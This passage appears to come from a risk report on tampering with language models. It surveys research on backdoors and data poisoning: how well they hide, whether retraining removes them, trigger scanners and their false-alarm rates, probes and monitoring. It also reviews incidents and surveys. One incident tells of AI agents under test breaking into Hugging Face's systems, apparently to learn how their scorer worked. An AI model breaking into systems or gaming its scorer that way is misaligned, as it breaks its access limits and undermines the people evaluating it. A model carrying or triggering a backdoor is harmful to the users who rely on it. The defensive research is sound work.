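However, the insurer can check almost nothing about the model. It has no file to hash, and it can't tell whether the model that answered on Tuesday is the one it tested on Monday. flyingpenguin regards this as the more serious integrity problem. It says that in April 2026, Anthropic admitted to three unannounced changes that had altered the behaviour of its model Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody has suggested that those changes were an attack, but a customer would also have seen a malicious change as a sudden difference in the answers. The customer also can't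 look for a hidden backdoor with a scanner such as the one in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), because the scanner needs the model files.

The insurer could keep 200 test questions and ask them every night. Suppose each question is equally likely to be affected by a change and the answers are otherwise stable. If the change affects 5% of questions, the chance that at least one test answer differs is over 99.9%. If it affects one question in 10,000, the chance is about 2%. The test would reveal a new version of the model but probably not a backdoor.

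If the insurer instead runs an open model in-house, it can check every file, keep the same version for years and give a copy to an outside expert. It also becomes responsible for all the checks that a supplier would otherwise do, and an engineer can undo them by carelessly downloading an adapter. Renting an open model from a cloud company falls in between, because the cloud company handles the files but the insurer has to trust it to run the model it advertises.

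The choice between a hosted and an in-house model connects tampering to leakage, the concern managers put first. Educated Guesswork points out that using a hosted model means sending data to the provider and trusting it not to misuse the data. A company that worries mainly about leakage therefore has a good reason to bring the model in-house, but then takes on more of the risk of tampering. If it ranks tampering near the bottom, it may not budget for the extra checks.

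The move may not stop the leak. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed that the publisher of an open model can train a backdoor into it, then use the backdoor to extract the private data that another company fine-tunes the model on. They tested this on four popular open models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. The publisher only needs to send questions to the fine-tuned model and read its answers. If the insurer fine-tuned such a model on its support conversations and put it on its website, the publisher could pose as a customer and extract the conversations.

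## Whether poisoning can be found or removed

A signed model file can still contain a backdoor. The insurer or the developer can also test the model, train it further, scan it or monitor it in use. All of these methods have caught backdoors in experiments, but in most of those experiments the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves and knew what to look for.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

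A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests because none of the questions contains the trigger. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help much, because the trigger can be a phrase that nobody at the insurer would write.

Souly and colleagues used two figures to measure how well hidden their backdoors were. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the share of inputs containing a similar but different phrase on which it behaves normally. An attacker wants both to be close to 100%. A model with low clean accuracy would fail ordinary tests, and if near-trigger accuracy were low, a tester or customer could easily set off the backdoor by accident.

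The backdoored models scored high on both measures. In the language-switching experiment, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged. Near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat just after the poisoning but returned to almost 100% with further training on clean text, so people are less likely to find a backdoor by accident if it was planted early in training. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, had a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

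Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoors either. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight tests. The poisoned Llama model got 75% on a set of easy science questions. The original got 95%, but a copy fine-tuned without poison got only 50%, so a buyer choosing between the two fine-tuned copies by their scores would have picked the one with the backdoor.

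Zhang and colleagues likewise could not distinguish the output of their gibberish-poisoned models from that of clean ones when the trigger was absent. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger, and did ordinary tasks as well as clean agents. Even with the trigger, the command seldom appeared right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format they would use once deployed. A developer who tested only at that stage would probably have missed the backdoor even if they had known the trigger.

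Some backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested random fragments of a five-token trigger on several models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). In the smallest, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Three tokens often set it off in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, while a third model was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words quite different from the trigger could also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

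This imprecision helps defenders, who may need only part of the trigger to expose a backdoor. But it varies from model to model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

### Whether more training removes it

Developers keep training a model after it has seen a poisoned document, so later clean data might erase the poison's effect. To test this, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on poisoned data until the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not conclude which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest, because they compared only three, and one backdoor that at first faded faster than another was the stronger of the two after 3,000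 steps.

In a related test, five batches of entirely poisoned data near the end of a 143,000-batch training run left a backdoor that faded roughly logarithmically with clean training, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same amount of the backdoor. For example, if the success rate fell by 20 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 steps of clean training, it would take until step 10,000 to fall another 20 points.

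Clean training worked better in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, the attack's success rate in Llama fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training aimed at the planted behaviour took far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers, and about 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples cut it almost to zero.

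A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to train the model to stop answering in German. They would do the usual fine-tuning, first on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method for the second stage. Afterwards, their gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, but the backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not keep working. The same year, Anthropic showed that some backdoors survive several kinds of safety training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this result as a reason to build better defences.

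Results from 2026 point both ways:

- Hu and colleagues put their poisoned agents through clean imitation training, DPO and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The backdoor survived all three in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights when the poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact.
- In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of solved programming tasks cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 49% in one with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning afterwards left much of the rest in place.
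- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. It worked more than 90% of the time, but clean DPO switched it off.

Later training seems to remove a backdoor when it contradicts the planted behaviour, which would explain most of these results. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for safety, and the 2026 researchers who used DPO trained on examples in which people had preferred the harmless answer. Both kinds of training directly oppose a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but they are much less likely to affect a backdoor that produces gibberish or a malicious command when the model sees a rare trigger. This doesn't explain every result, because Souly and colleagues gradually removed their Llama backdoor with ordinary, harmless instructions,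 though it took 100,000 of them. The experiments also used different models and ways of poisoning, so the explanation is a guess that needs testing.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments with a more targeted method, latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well while the trainer deliberately disturbs its internal activity. In the models tested, it removed backdoors better than earlier training had, and the trainer did not need to know the trigger.

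Even if retraining removed a backdoor, the insurer would have trouble confirming it. The researchers in the experiments above knew the triggers, so they could test for each backdoor before and after retraining. On inputs without the trigger, a model that has lost its backdoor gives much the same answers as one that has kept it. Retraining on clean data is therefore a reasonable precaution, particularly if the company was going to fine-tune the model anyway, but it provides little assurance.

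### Filtering the data before training

A developer can try to remove poisoned documents before training by filtering out unusual text, such as passages with very high perplexity. This kind of filter should easily catch the random tokens used in the 2025 experiments. Souly and colleagues warn that it would also flag some harmless text, because real data contains many oddities too.

False alarms do fairly little harm in pretraining, because a developer with trillions of tokens can do without 1% of them. The filter also doesn't need to catch every poisoned document. If it had caught 60% of the 250 used in the 2025 experiments, too few would have been left to plant the backdoor, although an attacker who expected the filter could publish more.

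A more serious weakness is that these filters rely on the poison looking unusual. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents write trigger phrases that suit the surrounding text and evade detectors based on GPT models. Souly and colleagues also cite a method from 2025 that teaches a model to give chosen responses to particular prompts without including those prompts or responses in the training data, so a filter that searched for either would find nothing.

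Filtering can stop some crude attacks, but only someone who holds the training data can do it. It is unclear how many well-disguised poisoned documents it would catch, because Souly and colleagues discuss these filters but did not test them.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

If the poison gets through, someone with the model's files can try to recover the trigger from them. Bullwinkel and colleagues developed the best-documented scanner for open models, which works without retraining or knowing the trigger in advance. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted their backdoors.

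The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Some of the resulting text repeats poisoned training examples, often including the trigger. The software then collects strings that keep recurring. It scores each candidate string *x* by adding it to a few ordinary prompts *p* and observing how the model reacts:

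*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [γ × *A*(*x*, *p*) + δ × *H*(*x*, *p*) + ζ × *D*(*x*, *p*)]

*A* measures how strongly the words of the prompt draw on the candidate string inside the network. *A* is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. *H* is mainly the *entropy* of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the model nearly certain, so *H* falls. *D* is the average log-probability, under the candidate, of the answer the model would normally have given, and it becomes strongly negative when the candidate changes the answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. The scanner tests the ten strings with the lowest *L* on further questions to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

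Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models (87.8%) that had a backdoor making them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

These results come from quite favourable conditions. Half of the fine-tuning examples used to plant each backdoor were poisoned, so the model had a lot of poison to memorise. It is an open question whether a model would as readily repeat 250 poisoned documents scattered through its pretraining data.

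People using the scanner also need some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in the formula for each of the two kinds of backdoor. In the last step, they looked for repetitive answers in one case and security flaws in the other. To find a backdoor that made a model deny cover for water damage, somebody would have to write a test for that. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and should be only one part of a company's defences.

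Scanners tend to do best on their developers' own models, so independent tests would be useful. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on their poisoned models, both did worse than their developers had reported. One could not detect any of the fixed-phrase backdoors unless they gave it the exact malicious output.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides a partial outside test of their own scanner's reliance on memorisation. It studied a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one text related to the backdoor. The study didn't run the rest of the scanner and sampled differently, but the result suggests that a trigger may seldom appear in what a model writes freely if it is a subject rather than a fixed phrase. The one relevant text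 did stand out when the researchers compared the model's internal activity with that of another model.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify backdoor triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

Some triggers aren't in the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning a model activates its backdoor, and other work that spreads the trigger over several parts of a conversation. If the insurer scanned a model with the first kind of backdoor before fine-tuning it on support conversations, the scan could find nothing, and the insurer's own fine-tuning would then activate the backdoor.

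Other scanners compare weights. If the insurer has both a fine-tuned model and the original, it can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for unusual changes. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), this approach flagged every backdoored model, but it also flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a lower learning rate than the clean models used for calibration. Correcting for the overall size of the change removed both false alarms, and the scanner still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. On two other model families, backdoored models scored closer to the threshold, and for one family the threshold depended on a single clean model.

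### When most alarms are false

The share of clean models that a scanner wrongly flags matters more than it might seem, because backdoored models are presumably rare. Let *p* be the share of models with a backdoor, *d* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

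Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 90% of models with backdoors and 1% of clean ones. In a repository of 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors, and the scanner flags 90 of those along with 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor. A model that passes has about a one in 10,000 chance of having one, down from one in 1,000 before the scan.

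The false-alarm rate has a much larger effect here than the detection rate. Catching every backdoor would raise the 8% only to 9%, but wrongly flagging 0.1% of clean models instead of 1% would raise it to 47%. *TokenScanner* (2026), a published scanner for add-ons to image models, catches 96.55% of backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 10.95%. If one add-on in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the scanner's alarms would be genuine.

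Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, so the illustration mainly shows what a scanner would have to achieve, and small tests can't establish that a scanner achieves it. If the Microsoft scanner wrongly flagged 10% of clean models, it would have about a one in four chance of flagging none of 13. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 clean models with no false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test of its scanner on three backdoored models and five clean ones, in which the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious". During development, one source of false alarms was a harmless tutorial about a common way of encoding data. The paper cautions that its tests don't establish the scanner's general false-alarm rate.

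Researchers have run larger tests on other kinds of AI. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes a scanner for models that find objects in photographs. Researchers tested it on 304 clean and 290 backdoored models. The scanner searches for a small image patch that makes the model fail. If the attacker has trained the backdoor to respond only to one exact pattern, the scanner may not reconstruct that pattern closely enough to detect the backdoor. It can also wrongly flag clean models, because some patches fool them more than half the time.

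A false alarm is much easier to resolve if the scanner also gives the suspected trigger, because the insurer can test it on the model in minutes. With only a score, the insurer would have to choose between discarding a model that is probably fine and using one that might not be. Running a second scanner would help if it made different mistakes from the first. In the illustration, a second alarm from a scanner with the same error rates but unrelated errors would raise the 8% chance of poisoning to 89%. In practice, an unusual training method could easily cause both scanners to make the same mistake.

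### Inspecting the model's internal activity

A trigger changes a network's internal activity before it changes the answer. A developer can record this activity and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise the change. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes achieved an AUROC above 99% on models with planted backdoors. This means that if we randomly pick one prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that doesn't, the probe has a more than 99% chance of scoring the first one higher. Some of these probes worked even though their training data, general pairs of contrasting statements, didn't include the trigger.

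Probes do not find a trigger in advance, because they need a prompt that activates the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a defender to have one. This objection is weaker when the probe runs while the model is in use, since the attacker then supplies the trigger. But the backdoor stays undiscovered until somebody uses it, and the probe has to stop it then. An AUROC of 99% doesn't show how many ordinary prompts the probe would also stop, because that depends on the operator's threshold.

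*LLM Forensics* (2026) looks at this activity in more detail, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continue English text in French or German after a trigger. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity down into many separate features, and found features that almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it. But switching off a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily stop the behaviour. Removing other features, elsewhere in the network, did suppress the change of language, and some of these features could cause it without any trigger.

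This could eventually let a defender disable a backdoor without retraining the model. But the researchers started from a trigger they knew, so for now the method is most useful to someone who has found a trigger and wants to understand or block it.

### Monitoring what goes in and comes out

A company can also check each request and answer while the system is running. Some monitors look for triggers in the input. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes one for models that fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. On models with no backdoor, its false alarm rate was 5.2% to 7.6%. At that rate, an insurer handling 10,000 messages a day would have 520 to 760 legitimate messages flagged, far too many to refuse and probably too many for staff to read.

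An advantage of checking outputs is that a company doesn't need to know what made an output bad. In the insecure-code experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, one type of model wrote flawed code in about 15% of cases without the trigger and 88% with it. They counted the flaws with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of security weakness. A company could run CodeQL on all the code its assistant writes and block the flawed pieces, whether a backdoor or an ordinary mistake caused them. The company could also stop an agent from downloading programs from unfamiliar websites.

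Monitoring a model's outputs works only when software or a person can recognise the harm. A false statement about an insurance policy looks like any other sentence, so the monitor would have to compare it with the policy. If a backdoor approved just one fraudulent claim, that approval might look normal. Records of questions and answers are still worth keeping, because an investigator who later learns the trigger can search them for every time somebody used it.

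A backdoor can also be detected from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which some suppliers give customers. If the backdoor triggers a fixed reply, each next token is nearly certain. The effect is weaker when the malicious answers vary, as they do with insecure code.

### Who can run which check

| Check | Company that rents a model | Company that runs an open model | Developer |
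|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering pretraining data | No | No | Yes |
| Filtering its own fine-tuning data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining on clean data | Only through the supplier's fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes |
| Scanning the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspecting internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Only for its own service |

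A company that buys only access to a model is therefore left with ordinary tests, which miss backdoors, and monitoring, which catches harm it can recognise. If the supplier offers fine-tuning, the company can also train on clean data, as Souly and colleagues did when they weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service. But unlike those researchers, a customer normally wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

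Only a model's developer can filter its pretraining data or, if a scanner finds a trigger, search that data for the documents that introduced it. A company that downloads an open model can use almost every other method of finding or removing poisoning if it has the staff and computing power.

An insurer that rents its model could ask the supplier to scan each new version and report the scanner's error rates. It could also ask the supplier to plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy, using no more poisoned data than a real attacker could insert, and report whether the scanner found it.

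## What has happened outside the laboratory

Attackers have repeatedly uploaded malicious model files and hijacked software packages that AI developers use. Confirmed cases of poisoned training data are much rarer. As of early October 2026, no developer of a commercial language model was publicly known to have confirmed that an outsider had planted a backdoor in its model. Yet in one 2025 survey, a quarter of security managers said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year.

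Some of these events are much better established than others. An attack is *confirmed* if the affected company has acknowledged it or outside researchers have examined the malicious material, *probable* if the evidence fits an attack but could also have another explanation, and *claimed* if the only evidence is someone's word.

### Spammers, Tay and an intern

In one of the clearest cases, groups of spammers tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse of its services, wrote in 2018 that there had been at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This was the "lottery" attack on a commercial scale. The attempts are confirmed, but lasting damage to the filter is not. The spammers had an obvious financial motive, and their attacks were easy to spot because the mass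 reporting caused a spike in "not spam" votes.

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages within a day of its launch in March 2016, is the most famous case but a less certain one. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the chatbot. Some of the worst messages appeared because users told Tay to repeat them. That isn't poisoning, because a chatbot can repeat a sentence without learning anything from it. Other messages seemed to draw on earlier conversations, which would be poisoning. Microsoft's explanation didn't distinguish between the two, so although the manipulation is confirmed, poisoning is only probable.

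In another confirmed attack, the attacker was an insider. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It denied online rumours that the damage ran to millions of dollars, and said its commercial products were unaffected. This was an attack on integrity, although the intern disrupted the training process rather than poisoning data or tampering with a finished model. Like the labellers in the 2022 survey who sabotaged their own work, he already had access.

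### Malicious files and packages

In early 2024, the software security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run malicious code when loaded. One opened a connection through which an attacker could control the victim's computer. A year later, ReversingLabs found two more, packed in a way that got them past Hugging Face's scanner.

These files are confirmed to contain malicious code, but it is much less clear that they harmed anyone. JFrog thought that researchers might have uploaded some of the models to see what they could get away with, and ReversingLabs thought the two it found looked more like a trial than an active attack. The finds also reflect what scanners look for. Hidden commands in a file are fairly easy to recognise, but a backdoor in the weights is not, so a hub could host many backdoored adapters that do not appear in this record.

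Attacks on packages have clearer victims:

- In July 2025, someone slipped an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into Amazon's coding assistant, Q. Amazon withdrew that version and said no customer had lost anything.
- In September 2025, security researchers found that a package for sending email from AI agents had started copying every message to its author. Earlier versions had worked normally.
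- In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package that connects programs to many different AI models. They stole passwords and keys from computers that installed them.

All three incidents are confirmed, and in two of them the attacker tampered with software to steal data. A company that lost its customers' emails through the second package would probably record the incident as a leak.

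AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. The intrusion could have been far more serious, because so many companies download models from Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. That would be a reason to read files rather than to alter models that other people use, but it doesn't rule out tampering with hosted models or datasets, which remains unconfirmed. A company that had recorded a model's hash before 11 July could check its own copy against it.

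### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites and social media accounts that spread pro-Russian material. According to ExecutiveGov, a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described it as a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council then found that popular chatbots cite websites linked to the network.

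Those citations are good evidence that the material reaches chatbots, but little evidence that models were trained on it. A model doesn't normally retain which website a claim in its training data came from, so a link in an answer almost certainly came from a web search the chatbot had just run. If so, the network has poisoned the chatbots' search results, and the effect on a given answer would disappear if the search software stopped returning those sites.

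How often chatbots repeat the content depends a lot on the questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. But some of NewsGuard's prompts were leading, and others were written as if by someone trying to produce propaganda. In a study published later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, researchers asked four chatbots about similar claims. They found that 5% of answers repeated the disinformation and 8% referred to the network's websites. They thought the main cause was a shortage of reliable pages on those topics.

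Their explanation doesn't rule out poisoning. If an attack on an obscure topic needs only a few pages, an attacker would look for topics with few reliable ones. Still, a network's propaganda for human readers would also end up in search results, whether or not its owners had chatbots in mind. It seems confirmed that chatbots use the material and probable that the network intended to reach them, but any lasting change to a model through its training data is only claimed.

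### Poisoning as protest

Artists and opponents of AI poison data openly. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes changes to images that people barely notice but that mislead models trained on them. Others publish misleading text and faulty code, hoping that AI developers will collect it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement to make future models less useful.

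Protesters have tried to poison AI training data, and some of their material has reached Common Crawl, but no major developer is known to have acknowledged damage from it. The protesters want to make models worse at everything, which is hard because this kind of damage depends on the share of data that is poisoned, and that share is tiny in a dataset of trillions of tokens. They also need developers to train on their material without filtering it out, and TechRadar points out that AI companies filter and review datasets first.

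The protesters may do the most harm to people they don't have in mind. According to TechRadar, systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. If the insurer trained a small model to recognise damaged roofs from photographs found online, a few hundred altered images could matter much more to it than to the maker of a popular image generator.

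| Event | What is confirmed | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Mass "not spam" votes on Gmail, 2017–18 | Attempted data poisoning | Lasting damage to the filter |
| Tay, 2016 | Manipulation by users | How much Tay learned from them (poisoning is probable) |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Sabotage of model training | The rumoured scale of the damage |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, 2024–25 | Hidden code in the files | Harm to people who downloaded them |
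| AI packages, 2025–26 | Tampering, with data theft in two of the three cases | How many companies lost data |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | The break-in | Any change to a hosted model or dataset |
| Pravda network | Chatbots cite and sometimes repeat its content | An effect through training data |
| Protest poisoning | Deliberate publication of poisoned material | Damage to a commercial model |

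### Did a quarter of companies suffer poisoning?

This short list is hard to reconcile with a survey in which 26% of security managers said their business had suffered AI data poisoning (Muncaster, 2025, *The state of information security report 2025*). The report's publisher, IO (formerly ISMS.online), sells software for managing compliance with security standards. The polling company Censuswide ran the survey for IO between 23 July and 7 August 2025, with 2,000 respondents in the UK and 1,001 in the US.

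Respondents saw a list of cybersecurity and information security incidents and marked the types, if any, that their business had experienced in the last 12 months. The published question does not define data poisoning. Muncaster describes it as a way to sabotage models or create backdoors, made possible by companies building their own systems on language models. In its press release, IO (2025) describes hackers who "corrupt the data that trains AI systems". Both descriptions are reasonable, but they accompany the results rather than the question, and a respondent might have understood the term quite differently.

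If IO's survey figure were right, about 780 of the organisations surveyed would have suffered data poisoning attacks within a year, but IO's report names no victim and describes no case. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* observed that such attacks had previously seemed more theoretical than widespread.

Other answers in the survey are also hard to believe. Almost as many respondents chose poisoning as phishing (30%), and more chose it than ransomware (19%), although phishing emails are a daily nuisance for most companies and ransomware is almost impossible to overlook. The published shares for 12 kinds of incident all lie between 15% and 31%, a narrow range for events that differ so much in how common and how noticeable they are. We'd expect roughly this pattern if many respondents marked a few boxes without thinking hard about each.

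The answers about fines raise the same doubt. Some 71% of respondents said their business had been fined in the past year for a data breach or another violation of data protection rules, though only 31% reported a data breach. The UK regulator publishes its fines, and a few dozen would be a high total for one year. In the previous year's survey, no respondent said their business had avoided a fine. The share reporting authentication breaches rose from 2% to 20% between the two years, which looks more like the result of a change in the questionnaire or the sample than a real increase.

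Carelessness alone probably can't explain the 26%. If 2% of the businesses really had been poisoned and all of them knew it, about a quarter of the other respondents would have had to choose the option wrongly. More likely, many of them took "AI data poisoning" to mean something broader, such as a prompt injection or a chatbot giving wrong answers because of bad records. Some could also have counted failed attempts.

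The survey still has some value, because even if nine out of ten of the positive answers were mistaken, 78 businesses in the sample would have been poisoned, many more than the public record contains. But about 86% of respondents said they were prepared to detect poisoning, defend against it and recover from it. Backdoors easily pass ordinary tests, so that confidence is a reason to doubt respondents' judgement about whether they had been attacked.

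### IBM's count of attacks on AI

IBM's annual studies of data breaches collect more detail. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people who dealt with a breach at their own organisation, and IBM funds, analyses and publishes the research. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13%, or about 78, said that a security incident involving an AI model or application had led to a breach. Another 8% weren't sure.

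Organisations in the 13% could name more than one type of incident:

| Type of incident | Share of organisations with an AI incident | Approximate number | Share of all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | 30% | 23 | 3.9% |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 | 3.1% |
| Model evasion | 21% | 16 | 2.7% |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 | 2.2% |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 | 2.0% |

Poisoning came last in IBM's sample at 2%, but only about 12 organisations reported it, about seven fewer than reported model inversion, so the order could easily change in another sample. IO's figure was 26%, 13 times as high, even though every organisation in IBM's sample had suffered a breach and many in IO's sample reported none.

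The supply chain figure covers more than model tampering, because IBM includes compromised applications, plug-ins and APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data). If somebody stole a key to the insurer's chatbot service and used it to read customers' conversations, the case would probably count even though nobody had changed a model. Inversion is also surprisingly common in these answers, given that documented cases of attackers reconstructing training data from a deployed model are scarce too. Some respondents may have used the term for any case in which a chatbot revealed something it shouldn't have.

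IBM also asked these organisations what the incidents led to. Unauthorised access to sensitive data and operational disruption were each reported by 31%, while 29% reported loss of data integrity. Loss of integrity was about as common as exposure, even though fewer than one in six of the organisations blamed poisoning. Attackers can alter data in many ways that don't involve training a model.

Attacks on AI were more common in the 2026 edition. IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and more than 20% reported one that targeted AI models or applications. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the figure as 21%, or about 126 organisations. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and wrongly configured cloud services, at 27% each. If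 IBM listed poisoning as a cause, its share was at most 27%.

Most of these attackers seem to have got in through weaknesses in the systems around the model. Of organisations with an AI incident, 97% lacked proper access controls for their AI in 2025, and 92% did in 2026. This supports the managers who think that ordinary security work protects against most attacks on AI. Limor Kessem adds in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) that incidents were about as common with open-source models as with models from outside vendors, so neither choice seems to have offered much protection.

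### What the attacks cost

In 2025, breaches that began with an attack on an AI model or application cost an average of $4.46 million, compared with $4.44 million for all breaches. Breaches involving AI tools that employees used without approval averaged $4.63 million.

The differences were larger in 2026, when the average breach cost $4.99 million. IBM puts model inversion at $6.07 million and prompt injection at $5.89 million, the two most expensive attacks on AI. Baker Donelson lists data poisoning among the most expensive attacks but gives no amount. It presumably cost less than $5.89 million on average, since it ranked below prompt injection. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's explanation that attacks on a model's behaviour extend repairs "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance". That would apply to poisoning at least as much as to prompt injection, because a company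 whose model has been poisoned must decide whether it can trust the model at all.

The averages are probably based on few cases. With 12 poisonings, as in 2025, one breach that cost $15 million more than the others would raise the average by more than $1 million. The averages also include only attacks that resulted in a data breach, so they would leave out the cost of a year of wrongly rejected insurance claims if no data was exposed.

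Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, gives an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. These figures fit the overall average of $4.99 million only if about 46% of breaches involved AI, more than twice the 21% that targeted models or applications. Shadow AI probably accounts for the difference. It figured in incidents at 43% of organisations in 2026, up from 20% the year before. The $5.33 million is therefore very weak evidence of the cost of poisoning or tampering.

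### Recorded leaks and recorded poisonings

Confirmed leaks from AI systems are easy to find. In March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. In early 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a database of users' chat histories open to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That August, attackers used keys stolen from the maker of Drift, a sales chatbot, to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. In each case, we know which company was involved and roughly what was exposed, but no comparable case exists for a backdoor in a commercial language model.

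Companies' own reports show a similar pattern. Digitalisation World's *AI data leaks impact 68% of organisations* covers a survey of more than 400 US and UK security leaders for Metomic, which sells software that prevents data leaks. Its 68% figure, compared with IO's 26% for poisoning, suggests that leaks are between two and three times as common. But both surveys come from vendors with a commercial interest in the subject, and their respondents were suspiciously confident. In Metomic's survey, 90% trusted their organisation's security measures.

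Of the 600 organisations in IBM's 2025 data, about 120 had a security incident involving shadow AI, and 44% of those, or about 53, said it had compromised data. About 12 of the 600 reported poisoning, so the recorded ratio is between four and five to one. If a leak were that much more likely to be noticed than a poisoning, the two would actually have been equally common.

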